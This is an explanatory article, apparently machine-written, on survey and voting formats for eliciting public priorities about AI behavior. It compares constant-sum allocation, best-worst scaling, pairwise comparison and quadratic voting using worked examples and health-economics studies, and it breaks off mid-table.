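# Survey and voting formats for collecting public priorities about AI behavior: constant-sum, best-worst, pairwise and quadratic

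## What developers ask the public, and how a format can be judged

Companies that build AI models write down how they want those models to behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies have also begun to ask members of the public what a model should value and which dangers matter most. The answers depend on who replies, which options are listed and how the ballot is designed. A person who can divide 100 points among four concerns reports something different from a person who can name only one. Most research on designing such ballots comes from outside AI, from survey methodology, health economics and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences combine into one decision.

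### Why developers ask

Some choices about a model's behavior have no technical answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts them with mathematics, where success can be tested objectively and an intelligent model can often do without detailed rules. A more intelligent model would not settle these choices, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model could simply write it or first raise the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without moralizing, but other people might disagree.

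Developers also have a legitimacy problem. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology's development and use, against 43% for independent experts. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that, in a poll of 1,502 registered voters, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide AI's future rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll's client was a new organization of Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had targeted, so the result deserves some caution. The same voters put AI last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. People can want a say in something they seldom think about, and a question's wording and format probably sway such opinions more easily than settled ones.

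People also seem to want to answer for themselves. Prabhu (2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individuals in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Most of the 746 participants preferred taking part in person, but they preferred the agents to giving their input to a single AI model.

### Two uses and two kinds of question

Public priorities can shape a model's rules or its training. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude draws on it to produce training data and rank possible responses, so adding a principle can change how later models behave. Public priorities can also guide spending, such as how much of a safety budget should go to preventing misuse and how much to protecting private data. OpenAI covers the corresponding subjects in separate documents, with the Model Spec addressing behavior and the Preparedness Framework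 addressing risks from the most advanced capabilities and the safeguards they require.

The choice of ballot depends partly on whether the results will set a budget or rules for a model's behavior. Money spent on one risk cannot be spent on another, so a budget-setter needs numerical weights. Weights of 35 and 20, for example, would lead to different staffing levels. A model can be both accurate and discreet in most conversations, and the priority between those rules matters only when they conflict, so for some rules a reliable ranking may be enough.

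Respondents can state general priorities, or they can judge sample answers and leave the developer to infer their priorities. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) used sample answers, asking about 1,000 people to rank four candidate answers to each prompt. The argument for this method, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is that people recognize acceptable behavior far better than they can describe it. However, the method adds a step of inference, and OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged differences "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles". By contrast, a respondent who states a general priority by giving privacy 20 points out of 100 has weighed it against everything else on the list, but has not said what a model should do when a worried parent asks how to read a teenager's messages.

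Developers can also survey people without giving them a list of items. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Interviews like these are a good source of items for a ballot, but they do not by themselves measure how much weight people give each item.

### The same problem in health care

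Health agencies met this problem well before AI developers did. *What attributes should be included in a discrete choice experiment* notes that even the wealthiest countries cannot pay for every treatment that would help somebody. Evidence on how well rival treatments work cannot show what value to place on their outcomes, which *Priority-setting for achieving universal health coverage* treats as a separate issue for policy-makers. British policy documents had already named public views as one criterion when Ryan, Scott and colleagues (2001) reviewed the techniques for collecting them in *Eliciting public preferences for healthcare*. They concluded that "there is no single, best method to gain public opinion", but they recommended several techniques, including the discrete choice experiment, a survey in which respondents choose between described alternatives and the analyst estimates the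 weight of each feature from their choices. The parallel with AI is close for a safety budget, where claims also exceed the money available, but looser for rules of behavior.

### Four formats

An item is one candidate priority, such as "protect privacy". A format consists of the question a respondent is asked, the permitted answers and any budget.

In a constant-sum format, each respondent divides a fixed number of points, often 100, among the items. Giving one item more points leaves fewer for the others. The answer shows both the order in which the respondent ranks the items and how much they prefer one to another.

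Best-worst scaling breaks a long list into several small sets. The respondent picks the most and least important items in each set, and the analyst builds a scale from the picks.

In pairwise comparison, respondents see two options at a time and pick one. Each answer takes seconds but provides little information, so the method needs many answers. A 2023 survey for OpenAI on AI risks used this format.

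Quadratic voting gives each respondent a budget of credits to spend on votes, and n votes on one item take n squared credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, and ten take 100. A respondent with 100 credits can therefore put ten votes on a single item or five on each of four items. Because each extra vote on an item takes more credits than the last, people should reserve many votes for what they care about intensely.

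Percentages from different question formats cannot be compared directly, even within one survey. Anthropic asked respondents to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. It let them flag any number of 20 possible harms and rate each one, and 64% were worried about job loss. These figures do not show that Americans fear unemployment more than they hope for cures, because respondents had to choose each hope over 14 others but could flag every harm that worried them. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures.

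### Format and aggregation rule

The aggregation rule is the calculation that turns the ballots into one result, and it is a separate choice from the format. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, use the software terms "frontend" for the format and "backend" for the rule.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much the voting rule can matter. Twenty-three voters rank three options, labelled X, Y and Z here. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX.

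- The Borda count awards 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Z wins with 25 points, ahead of Y with 24 and X with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is Z, and passes its six ballots to the voters' next choices. X then beats Y by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head contests, which in this case run in a circle: X beats Y 12 to 11, Y beats Z 13 to 10, and Z beats X 15 to 8. Dropping the narrowest of these results leaves Y on top.

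Nobody changed a ballot, and each option won once.

Developers can end up with a rule for combining people's preferences that they never deliberately chose. In the usual form of training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single scoring function, the reward model, to all their choices. Halpern and colleagues show that when people disagree, this procedure ranks answers by their Borda scores, at least with unlimited data and a fully flexible model. It therefore favors broadly acceptable answers over those with strong but narrower support. They add that writing a constitution does not avoid the problem, because someone must still combine people's views about the principles.

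*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) provides the best direct evidence on how voting formats and counting rules affect results. The researchers recruited about 1,800 people online to vote on how an imaginary city should spend 500,000 on local projects. Each person voted in one of four elections using one of six formats, including dividing 100 points among the projects. The researchers then counted the ballots under two rules. The greedy rule, which most cities use, funds projects in order of total support until the money runs out. The winning projects depended heavily on the format under this rule. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal share of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can cover the cost from their shares. Almost the same projects won under this rule whatever the format. The participants were paid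 crowd workers with no stake in the city, and projects such as a library had to be funded in full or not at all, whereas a safety budget can be divided. Even with these limits, the results are a reason to consider the counting rule as well as the format.

### An example with 100 people

However, some ballots have flaws that even a good rule cannot correct. Suppose a developer consults 100 people about four items: accuracy (A), misuse prevention (M), privacy (P) and support for minority languages (L). Each person has true weights for the items, adding up to 100, and the people fall into three groups.

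| Group | Accuracy (A) | Misuse prevention (M) | Privacy (P) | Minority-language support (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 people | 30 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| 10 people | 15 | 5 | 10 | 70 |

The simplest ballot lets each person name one item. Counting those first choices gives accuracy 60, privacy 30, minority-language support 10 and misuse prevention 0. But the 60 people in the largest group rank misuse prevention second, five points behind accuracy, and 90 of the 100 people give it at least 20 points. A developer who set a safety budget from this count would spend nothing on misuse prevention. A different aggregation rule would not help, because these ballots don't record second choices. All six formats that Fairstein and colleagues tried let voters express a view on several projects, which may partly explain why equal shares could produce nearly the same result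 from each.

### Four ways to judge a format

Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's answers agree when they are asked the same questions again, typically days or weeks later. It is a harder test than an attention check, because someone who passes an attention check may still answer differently a month later. Fairstein and colleagues checked attention by quizzing voters about the ballot they had just cast, and on average only 58 of the roughly 75 people in each arm passed.

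To measure agreement between two orders, researchers often use Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of items and check whether both orders put the same item higher. Then

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / total number of pairs

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. In the example, the largest group has the order A, M, P, L and the group of 30 has P, A, M, L. These orders agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two (A against P and M against P), so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Between the largest group and the ten people with the order L, A, P, M, it is about −0.33. Tau doesn't measure how far apart the items are. If someone's answer changed from A40 M35 P20 L5 to A90 M6 P3 L1 between two surveys, tau would still be 1. That is fine if the developer needs only an order, but badly misleading if the developer is dividing money.

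A format is valid if its answers track what people care about, judged for example by what they later do or pay. Reliability does not guarantee validity, since a respondent who always ticks the top item on the page is perfectly consistent. In the invented example, we can compare any result with the true weights. We cannot make that comparison for real respondents, and Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such "true" values correspond to anything real.

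Even when the true weights are known, it is not obvious how bad a given error is. Amster and colleagues imagine a voter whose ideal split of a budget among three issues is 50, 30 and 20, but who must choose among three other splits. A voter who minds the sum of the gaps should choose 41, 30, 29. One who minds large gaps disproportionately, and so squares the gaps before adding them, should choose 43, 40, 17. One who cares most about the issue with the largest percentage shortfall from its ideal should choose 43, 26, 31. In polls of Israeli voters, none of the standard measures consistently predicted most people's choices. Almost 90% did choose in line with a weaker assumption, roughly that a budget gets better as it moves toward one's ideal. So "closer to the true weights" is a sensible standard for judging a format, but the size of an error depends on a measure that people may not share.

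Manipulability is how far a person or group can improve the result for themselves by answering insincerely, coordinating or taking part more than once. It depends on both the format and the rule for combining answers. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks a sample answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating produces an average of 5, while a rating of 0 lowers the average to 4, closer to what the evaluator wants. If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 6 either way and the evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating. Every reasonable voting rule rewards insincerity in some situations, so the useful questions are how often this happens, how much a manipulator can gain, and how much they would need to know about everyone else.

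Minority representation is how far the group result reflects the priorities of a small group, and people mean two different things by it. One is a proportional share, in which a group with similar opinions has influence in proportion to its size, so the ten people who give minority-language support 70 points would steer about a tenth of the budget. The other is protection from the majority, which guarantees something however the other 90 people vote, such as a minimum quality of answers in every supported language. A tenth of the budget might not be enough to provide that minimum quality, and guaranteeing it would give the ten people no say over accuracy, privacy or misuse.

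## Dividing a fixed number of points: constant-sum

A constant-sum question includes an instruction about what the points stand for. In a sample question from Skedgel (2013), *Estimating societal preferences for the allocation of healthcare resources*, the respondent divides 100 points among five features of a treatment program, according to how much each should count in the decision to fund it. In the sample answer, the patients' poor health before treatment gets 40 points. The extra years of life and the patients' health after treatment get 25 each, and the other two features, including the number of patients treated, get 5 each.

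The analyst first divides each item's points by the respondent's total, so 40 points out of 100 become a weight of 0.40. This also repairs the answers of people whose points don't add up to 100. The analyst then averages each item's weight over all respondents. If the 100 people in the invented example all report their true weights, the averages, in points, are:

- accuracy: (60 × 40 + 30 × 30 + 10 × 15) / 100 = 34.5
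- misuse prevention: (60 × 35 + 30 × 20 + 10 × 5) / 100 = 27.5
- privacy: (60 × 20 + 30 × 45 + 10 × 10) / 100 = 26.5
- minority-language support: (60 × 5 + 30 × 5 + 10 × 70) / 100 = 11.5

Misuse prevention now comes second, although nobody chose it when each person could name only one item. But an average can hide how much of an item's support comes from a few people. Just ten people account for 7 of the 11.5 points for minority-language support.

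### What the points mean

Constant-sum is the only one of the four formats in which respondents state ratios outright. Someone who gives accuracy 40 points and privacy 20 has said that accuracy counts for twice as much. With best-worst scaling or pairwise comparison, the analyst has to estimate that ratio from respondents' choices. With quadratic voting, the analyst needs a theory of how people respond when each additional vote for an item uses more credits than the last.

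It is less certain whether people mean the ratios they state. Skedgel reports an argument that the answers are true ratio measurements because a limited budget forces people to make trade-offs, but adds that the method has no specific theoretical basis. It is also unclear whether a respondent is judging a feature in general or the particular level on offer. In a question about AI, a person might likewise give privacy few points because they don't care about it, or because they think models already protect it well enough.

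The issues people consider most important can also differ from the ones they think need the most money. Someone who regards privacy as vital but cheap to protect would give it many points for importance and a small share of a budget. A developer that wants to set a budget should therefore ask people how they would divide it.

### Arithmetic, round numbers and long lists

Even the requirement that the points add up to 100 can distort answers. Amster and colleagues asked people to divide a public budget among several issues, using a form that accepted only multiples of 5 and a total of exactly 100. A "Rescale" button adjusted totals that were off. In their illustration, a participant enters 91 for education, 4 for supporting those in need and 1 for cultural events, a total of 96. The button changes these to 90, 5 and 5. The participant gave four times as much to supporting those in need as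 to cultural events, but the rescaled answer gives them equal amounts.

People also favor simple splits. With three issues, the form allowed more than 200 answers, but 445 responses were 40/30/30 and another 284 were 50/25/25. The multiples-of-5 rule alone doesn't explain why so many people chose the same few splits.

Rounding can change a result when two items are close. Suppose the 60 people in the example's largest group round to tens and report 40, 30, 20 and 10 instead of 40, 35, 20 and 5. The average for misuse prevention falls from 27.5 to 24.5, which puts it behind privacy at 26.5, even though nobody's priorities have changed. A gap of a point or two between averages is therefore weak evidence about which item the public puts first, however many people took part.

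The simplest pattern, an equal split, was the most common answer when Amster and colleagues listed four issues, with 128 responses, ahead of 96 for 40, 20, 20 and 20. An equal split may be a sincere view or a way of finishing quickly. Skedgel warns that people can opt out of difficult trade-offs by giving every item the same number of points. If a fifth of each group in the example did this, the average for minority-language support would rise from 11.5 to 14.2 and the average for accuracy would fall from 34.5 to 32.6. Equal splits pull every item's average toward 25, so they make the public's priorities look more equal than they are.

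Equal splits also make the result depend on how the developer draws up the list. Amster and colleagues connect them with the "1/N rule", the tendency to spread resources evenly over whatever options are available. On a list of four items, someone who follows this rule gives misuse prevention 25 points. If the developer replaces that item with two, say "prevent cyberattacks" and "prevent biological weapons", the same person gives each of the five items 20 points, and misuse prevention now has 40. If a fifth of respondents did this and the change didn't affect anyone else's totals, the average for misuse prevention would rise from 27 to 30, within two points of the average for accuracy. A developer could cause this shift without noticing, by describing the risks it knows best in more detail. A sensible precaution is to give random halves of the sample differently grouped lists and compare the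 totals.

Long lists also leave few points for each item. With 100 points and 20 items, the length of Anthropic's list of harms, the average is only 5. Respondents who give points in multiples of ten can support at most ten items and must give the rest zero. A zero could then mean that they care slightly about a harm or not at all, and no ratio can be calculated between two zeros. Telling respondents to give every item some points would avoid the zeros, but Skedgel notes that an instruction to allocate points across all the items is likely to draw attention to ones they would otherwise have ignored.

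### Rating instead of dividing

Direct rating avoids the arithmetic. The respondent scores each item separately, typically from 0 to 10, and the analyst rescales the scores to add up to 100. Someone who rates the four items 8, 7, 4 and 1 gets weights of 40, 35, 20 and 5, the same as the largest group in the example.

Doyle, Green and Bottomley (1997), in *Judging Relative Importance*, concluded that direct rating and point allocation are not equivalent. In *Testing the Reliability of Weight Elicitation Methods*, Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) asked people to do each task twice and found that direct rating produced more stable weights. They then used each person's first and second sets of weights to choose among simulated options. Both sets led to the same choice 88% of the time with direct rating and 74% of the time with point allocation. Participants also preferred direct rating.

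The fixed total is a likely reason for the difference. If the person who rated the items 8, 7, 4 and 1 later feels more strongly about privacy, they can raise its rating from 4 to 6 without changing the others, so accuracy and misuse prevention keep their ratio of 8 to 7. A person dividing points who raises privacy from 20 to 30 has to take ten points from other items. If they take them all from accuracy, it drops from 40 to 30 and falls behind misuse prevention at 35, although the person's view of those two items hasn't changed.

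*Comparing the validity of numerical judgements* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2013) tested the accuracy of direct rating and point allocation by asking people to judge the lengths of lines on bar charts, a task with correct answers. Individuals were more accurate with direct rating, and they agreed with each other more. But group estimates that combined the individual judgments were equally accurate with either method.

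This is reassuring for a developer that wants only an average over thousands of people. It is less reassuring for one that wants to know what a few dozen speakers of a minority language think, because fewer individual errors cancel out in a small group. Errors also cancel only when they run in different directions. People who misjudge a line may err either way, but respondents who split their points equally are all pushed toward the same answer, and a larger sample does not remove that bias.

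Direct rating has its own weakness, because people can rate everything highly. Skedgel cites a 1985 comparison by Miethe in which many people who rated values called them equally important, so the ratings did little to separate them. Giving people an anchor can discourage this. *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods* (Bottomley and Doyle, 2001) tested a version called Max100, in which respondents give their most important item 100 and then rate the others relative to it. This comes close to asking for ratios without requiring the ratings to reach a total. But it still doesn't make people trade one thing for another, and requiring that trade is the main reason to use a constant sum for a budget.

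### Splitting a health budget between two programs

The most detailed comparison of dividing with choosing comes from health care. Skedgel, Wailoo and Akehurst (2013), in *Choosing vs. allocating*, recruited students at the University of Sheffield, students and staff at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, and physicians and staff at Halifax's health authority. They randomly assigned 256 of the 604 participants to a discrete choice experiment and the other 348 to what they call constant-sum paired comparisons. They made the second group larger because they expected more people to drop out of it.

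All respondents imagined being responsible for a health budget large enough to fund either of two programs but not both. The programs cost the same but differed in the patients' average age, their life expectancy and quality of life without treatment, their quality of life after treatment, the years of life they would gain and the number of patients. Respondents also saw each program's total gain in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. In the choice experiment, people picked one program. In the constant-sum version, they split the budget with a slider, and the number of patients treated in each program changed as they moved it. Each person did ten tasks, one of which repeated another with the two programs' positions swapped.

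More people finished the choice experiment (60%) than the splitting task (43%). About two-thirds of those who finished each version said the questions were difficult to answer, but the people who found splitting hardest had probably already dropped out.

In the repeated task, 96% of the choice group preferred the same program both times. In the constant-sum group, 79% gave the larger share to the same program both times or split equally both times. This comparison is unfair to the constant-sum format because the two groups saw different pairs of programs, and the choice group's pair was easier to answer consistently. The first time, 95% of the choice group had agreed on one program, compared with 77% of the constant-sum group. But the test was also lenient toward constant-sum, since someone who gave a program 90% of the budget and later 55% counted as consistent even though their ratio had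 changed.

Respondents split the budget equally less often than the researchers had expected. They did so in only 7% of answers, and gave everything to one program in 18%. Nobody split equally in more than five of the ten tasks.

The two formats also led to different conclusions about what people value. For each feature, the researchers took the difference in estimated value between its best and worst levels and divided it by the sum of these differences across all features.

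| Feature | Choosing, as published | Choosing, recalculated | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life after treatment | 46% | 39% | 50% |
| Years of life gained | 32% | 27% | 10% |
| Patients' age | 20% | 17% | 1% |
| Quality of life before treatment | 2% | 16% | 23% |
| Number of patients treated | not significant | not significant | 12% |
| Life expectancy before treatment | not significant | not significant | 5% |

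The recalculated column corrects what looks like a decimal error in the published shares. Both quality-of-life features ran from 0.1 to 0.9, so their shares should differ by the same factor as their coefficients in the statistical model (0.138 and 0.058), which is about 2.4. The published shares differ by a factor of 24. With the correction, the two formats' results differ much less on how far to favor patients who start out sicker.

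Some large differences remain in how the two groups traded off efficiency (as much health as possible for the money) against equity (priority for certain patients even if total health suffers). The model for the choice group implies that people would give up almost three years of life gained per patient to treat patients 30 years younger, compared with about half a year for the constant-sum group. The constant-sum group also cared about the number of patients treated, which had no significant effect in the choice group. Skedgel and colleagues suggested that watching this number change with the slider may have made it harder to ignore.

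Skedgel then repeated the comparison with a larger sample, mostly members of the Canadian public. This time both groups saw the same pairs of programs, and 656 people completed the choice experiment and 662 the constant-sum version. The share of stable answers to the repeated task fell to 73% for choosing and 63% for splitting. The advantage of choosing shrank from 17 percentage points to 10, which suggests that part of the original gap came from the lopsided pair.

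Several of the earlier differences in values disappeared or reversed. Both groups now favored younger patients to a similar degree, and the choice group gave more weight than the constant-sum group to the number of patients treated, so the slider explanation did not hold up. The constant-sum group gave more weight to patients' quality of life before and after treatment, and the choice group gave more weight to extra years of life. The format clearly affects the estimated values, but predictions based only on the first study would have been wrong about several of the effects.

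Skedgel also included a pair in which one program produced better health outcomes and the two were otherwise alike. In the choice experiment, 95% picked the better program, but in the constant-sum version only 69% gave it the larger share. Another 11% split the budget equally, and about 20% gave more money to the program that did less good. Skedgel suggests a possible "compassion bias", in which people who must decide how much to leave for the less favored group start to feel responsible for it. If so, splitting might reflect how people would act in real life better than choosing does. But some of these respondents may have misread the slider, and Skedgel proposes interviews to find out what people were thinking.

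Equal splits were more common this time, at 12% of answers, though only eight people split equally in every task. Four of the eight finished in less than half the usual time, and only two rated fair distribution as their most important consideration, so for most of them the equal split probably didn't express a belief in equality. In a similar German study by Schwappach, 11% of respondents split equally in every task, so a developer can't assume the problem will always be small.

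All these results come from dividing a budget between two programs. A single slider does the arithmetic, leaves only one number to decide and can't produce a long row of zeros. A person dividing 100 points among 20 concerns must decide 19 numbers, and Skedgel expected the task to be more demanding with a longer set of features. So the Canadian figures of 63% stable answers and 12% equal splits are probably optimistic for long lists.

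### From a stated split to a utility function

Even if people report their ideal budget accurately, a developer can rarely give anyone exactly that budget, so it also needs to know how much people mind departures from it. A utility function would describe this by assigning a level of satisfaction to every possible budget, but the points in someone's ideal budget aren't enough to determine one.

The points can't be taken literally as the value of each unit of spending. A person in the largest group of the example divides the points 40, 35, 20 and 5. Under the literal reading, spending all 100 units on accuracy would score 100 × 40 = 4,000, while the person's own split would score only 40 × 40 + 35 × 35 + 20 × 20 + 5 × 5 = 3,250. The highest-scoring budget is therefore one that the respondent could have asked for and didn't.

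A more careful reading treats the split as a target, as do the distance measures that Amster and colleagues tested. After entering their ideal budget, people chose between pairs of budgets, some of which included their own ideal as an attention check. In more than a third of the responses, the person rejected their ideal at least once. Carelessness probably explains much of this, since many of those who failed did so on a question with their ideal budget displayed directly above it. Still, the failures show that people can produce a neat set of numbers with little thought.

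The people who passed mostly preferred budgets nearer their ideal, but problems arose when a budget was better on one issue and worse on another.

The usual distance formulas assume that a gap of 10 points matters equally on every issue, and equally whether it is an increase or a cut. The researchers moved the same gaps from issue to issue, or turned increases into cuts, and checked whether people's choices stayed the same. Only 8 of 73 people were fully consistent with the first assumption, and only 3 of 61 with the second. Giving each issue its own weight didn't solve the problem. If that model were right, people would rank the same kinds of departure in the same order whatever their size, but only 12 of 65 did.

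The clearest evidence that points can misrepresent priorities comes from a smaller poll, which included 31 people who had given two issues exactly the same amount. Someone whose ideal was 40, 30 and 30, for example, might compare 40, 15 and 45 with 40, 45 and 15. If equal amounts meant equal concern, people's choices across ten such pairs should have been close to random. Instead, 13 people favored the same issue every time and three more did so almost every time, so these 16 cared more about protecting one issue despite giving both the same amount.

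The participants were Israeli panel members judging public budgets, and some results changed with the setting. In one comparison, most of the consistent participants gave answers that fitted one formula for a national budget and a different one for a municipal budget. Answers about an AI company's safety budget could follow another pattern, so a developer should not use a formula from this study.

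However, it could borrow the method. In the example, the average budget gives accuracy 5.5 fewer points than the largest group wants, and misuse prevention 7.5 fewer. The group's answers don't show which cut its members would mind more. A developer could find out by following the constant-sum question with a few realistic budgets, showing them in pairs and asking people which they prefer.

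## Picking the most and least important: best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, which market researchers call MaxDiff, respondents pick the most important and the least important item from each small set. They don't assign numbers, so they avoid the arithmetic of a constant-sum question.

When a respondent marks the most and least important of five items, those two picks put seven of the ten possible pairs in order. The item marked "most" ranks above the other four, and the item marked "least" also ranks below the middle three. The order of those three remains unknown.

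### Building the sets

An item that often appeared beside low-priority items would get too many "most" picks, so the analyst balances the sets. In a fully balanced design, every item appears equally often, and every pair of items appears together equally often. For the four items in the running example (accuracy A, misuse prevention M, privacy P and minority-language support L), the analyst can use all four sets of three: AMP, AML, APL and MPL. Each item then appears three times and each pair twice.

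Full balance is much harder with a long list. With 20 items in sets of four, each item must appear equally often with each of the 19 others, but only three of them fit in a set with it, so it must appear at least 19 times. That takes 95 sets, far more than most people would answer. Mühlbacher, Kaczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling*, describe dividing a large design into blocks and assigning respondents to them at random. Together, the respondents then cover the full design, though each person answers only part of it.

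*From Perception to Punchline* (2025), a study in which people ranked internet memes, gives a common rule that the number of questions per person should be three to five times the number of items, divided by the size of each set. For 20 items in sets of four, each person answers 15 to 25 questions and sees each item three to five times.

### From picks to scores

The simplest score for an item is

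score = (times picked as most important − times picked as least important) / times shown

It runs from −1, for an item the respondent always marks as least important, to 1, for one they always mark as most important. In the example, the 60 people in the largest group rank the items A, M, P, L. They pick accuracy as most important in all three sets that include it, and misuse prevention in MPL. They pick privacy as least important in AMP and minority-language support in the other three sets. If the other two groups also answer according to their true weights, the scores are:

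| Group | A | M | P | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| 30 people | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 people | 0.33 | −1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Average of all 100 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.80 |

Privacy now scores higher than misuse prevention, which led by 27.5 to 26.5 when the same people divided points. The order changed because best-worst scores reflect how many places apart people rank two items, not how many points separate them. The group of 60 ranks misuse prevention one place above privacy, the group of 30 ranks privacy two places above misuse prevention, and the group of ten ranks privacy one place above, so privacy leads by 70 places to 60. In points, the first group's gap of 15 per person adds up to 900 for misuse prevention, while the other two groups' gaps of 25 and 5 add up to 800 for privacy.

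So if people answer with perfect consistency, balanced sets like these show only how each person ranks the items, and the average scores give the same information as the items' average win rates in head-to-head comparisons.

### The choice model

Real respondents are less consistent, and the analyst can use this to estimate how far apart priorities are in importance. A respondent will sometimes put accuracy above misuse prevention and sometimes below it if the two seem almost equally important, but will rarely switch if they seem far apart.

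The usual model gives each item i a value v(i) and assumes that people tend to choose the pair of items that are furthest apart in value, with some random error. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (2025) states the idea without the error: the gap between the two chosen items is larger than the gap for any other pair in the set. With the error included, the probability of picking i as most important and j as least important is

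P(i most, j least) = exp(v(i) − v(j)) / sum of exp(v(k) − v(l)) over every ordered pair k, l in the set

Suppose a set contains accuracy, misuse prevention and minority-language support, with values of 2, 1 and 0. The model predicts that people will pick misuse prevention as most important and minority-language support as least important 20% of the time. If the value of misuse prevention is instead 1.5, closer to that of accuracy, this rises to 31%. The analyst starts with the observed picks and estimates the values that best explain them.

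*How Good Is Best-Worst Scaling?* (Orme, 2018) tested the method on 750 artificial respondents programmed with known values for nine items. The estimates came within 0.1 of the true values on a scale from 0 to 5. Orme works for Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for best-worst surveys. The greater problem is that the artificial respondents made the kind of errors the model assumes, so the test shows that the calculation is sound but not that real people make those errors.

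Analysts often convert the estimated values into percentages by taking exp(v) for each item and dividing by the total. The results look like constant-sum weights, but they also depend on how consistently people answer, so it would be a mistake to copy them into a safety budget. For example, values of 2, 1.5 and 0 become 57%, 35% and 8%. If the same people answered more consistently and the gaps between the values doubled, the percentages would be 72%, 27% and 1%, even though their priorities hadn't changed. A companion paper on the theory, *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* (Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues, 2016), explains that choice models generally mix strength of preference with consistency in this way.

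### Scores are relative

The scores in the example would add up to zero whatever the 100 people thought. Someone who considers all four items vital will produce the same scores as someone who considers all four trivial, if they rank them in the same order. Misuse prevention scored zero because 60 people ranked it second and 40 ranked it lower, which doesn't mean that people are indifferent to it.

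In *Test-Retest Reliability of Case 1 Best-Worst Scaling* (Vo, Woode and Chen, 2026), members of the Australian public weighed 20 priorities for AI in health care. Involving patients and the public in developing AI was among the least important, but the list also included AI not causing harm and AI being accurate. People can want a say in how companies develop AI and still consider both of those more important.

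An anchoring question adds the missing information. After the best-worst questions, the respondent says whether particular items pass a fixed threshold, such as being "important" rather than "not important". Asking about every item would take too long, so Orme's version ranks each respondent's items and covers only a few of them. With nine items, it covered those ranked first, third, sixth and ninth. The analyst then places the threshold on the same scale as the items. An AI developer could ask whether an item is important enough to delay a model's release. The answers would show whether all the items pass that threshold or only the top two.

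People tend to put more items above the threshold when their answers have no consequences. *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity* tested anchored surveys with 448 people and found that hypothetical versions overestimated demand for products. Giving the answers real consequences improved predictions of what people chose, regardless of the anchoring method. A survey about AI can't easily impose a real consequence, such as a delayed model, so respondents will probably put too many items above the threshold. Stating the trade-off in the question might help.

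### Asking again after a few minutes

Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, recruited people online to judge ten life values, including benevolence, security and power. One group of 100 answered best-worst questions twice in a single session. The design had 11 sets of five or six values, in which each value appeared six times and each pair three times. Another group of 101 dragged all ten values into order twice.

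Average agreement between the first and second answers, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.69 for best-worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking. The difference was clearest in the middle of the list. On the second attempt, 81% of people who ranked the values put a different one in sixth place, and 54% put a different one in first. Best-worst scaling doesn't force people to separate values they feel much the same about, and the average respondent's ten values had only about seven different scores.

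The best-worst experiment was more reliable than ranking but took longer, averaging 8.6 minutes against 4.6. Part of the reliability advantage may come from asking more questions, since random errors are more likely to cancel out across 22 picks than in a single ranked list.

Memory may also have helped. Respondents saw the same 11 sets again within minutes and could have recalled some of their answers. They had also considered each value six times during the first round, which might have firmed up vague opinions, in which case the questionnaire itself produced some of the stability. The layout also favored best-worst scaling, because the values kept the same positions within each set, while the ranking task began with a shuffled list. Anyone inclined to pick from the same part of the screen would therefore look consistent in best-worst scaling but not in ranking.

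The experiment compared best-worst scaling only with ranking, not with constant-sum, pairwise comparison or quadratic voting. Choosing between best-worst scaling and ranking made little difference to the group results. The average answers from the two tasks had the same top five values in the same order, and only two of the ten values swapped places. A developer that needs only the public's overall order for about ten items could save time by asking for a ranking.

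Vo and colleagues repeated the Australian survey after a longer gap of six months and found good agreement on how important the 20 priorities were. Accuracy, privacy and AI not causing harm were at the top both times. However, they analyzed only the 316 people who said their attitudes to AI hadn't changed, which removed the people most likely to give different answers. Their measure also seems to compare each priority's importance to the whole group, which can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

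### Changing an item's label

Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing how an item is described. Each value had a short name, such as "benevolence", and a list of examples, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving". Before they began, everyone saw a table matching the names to the examples. About a third of each group then saw the names in one round and the examples in the other.

| Format | Same labels both times | Different labels |
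|---|---|---|
| Best-worst scaling | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Ranking | 0.55 | 0.31 |

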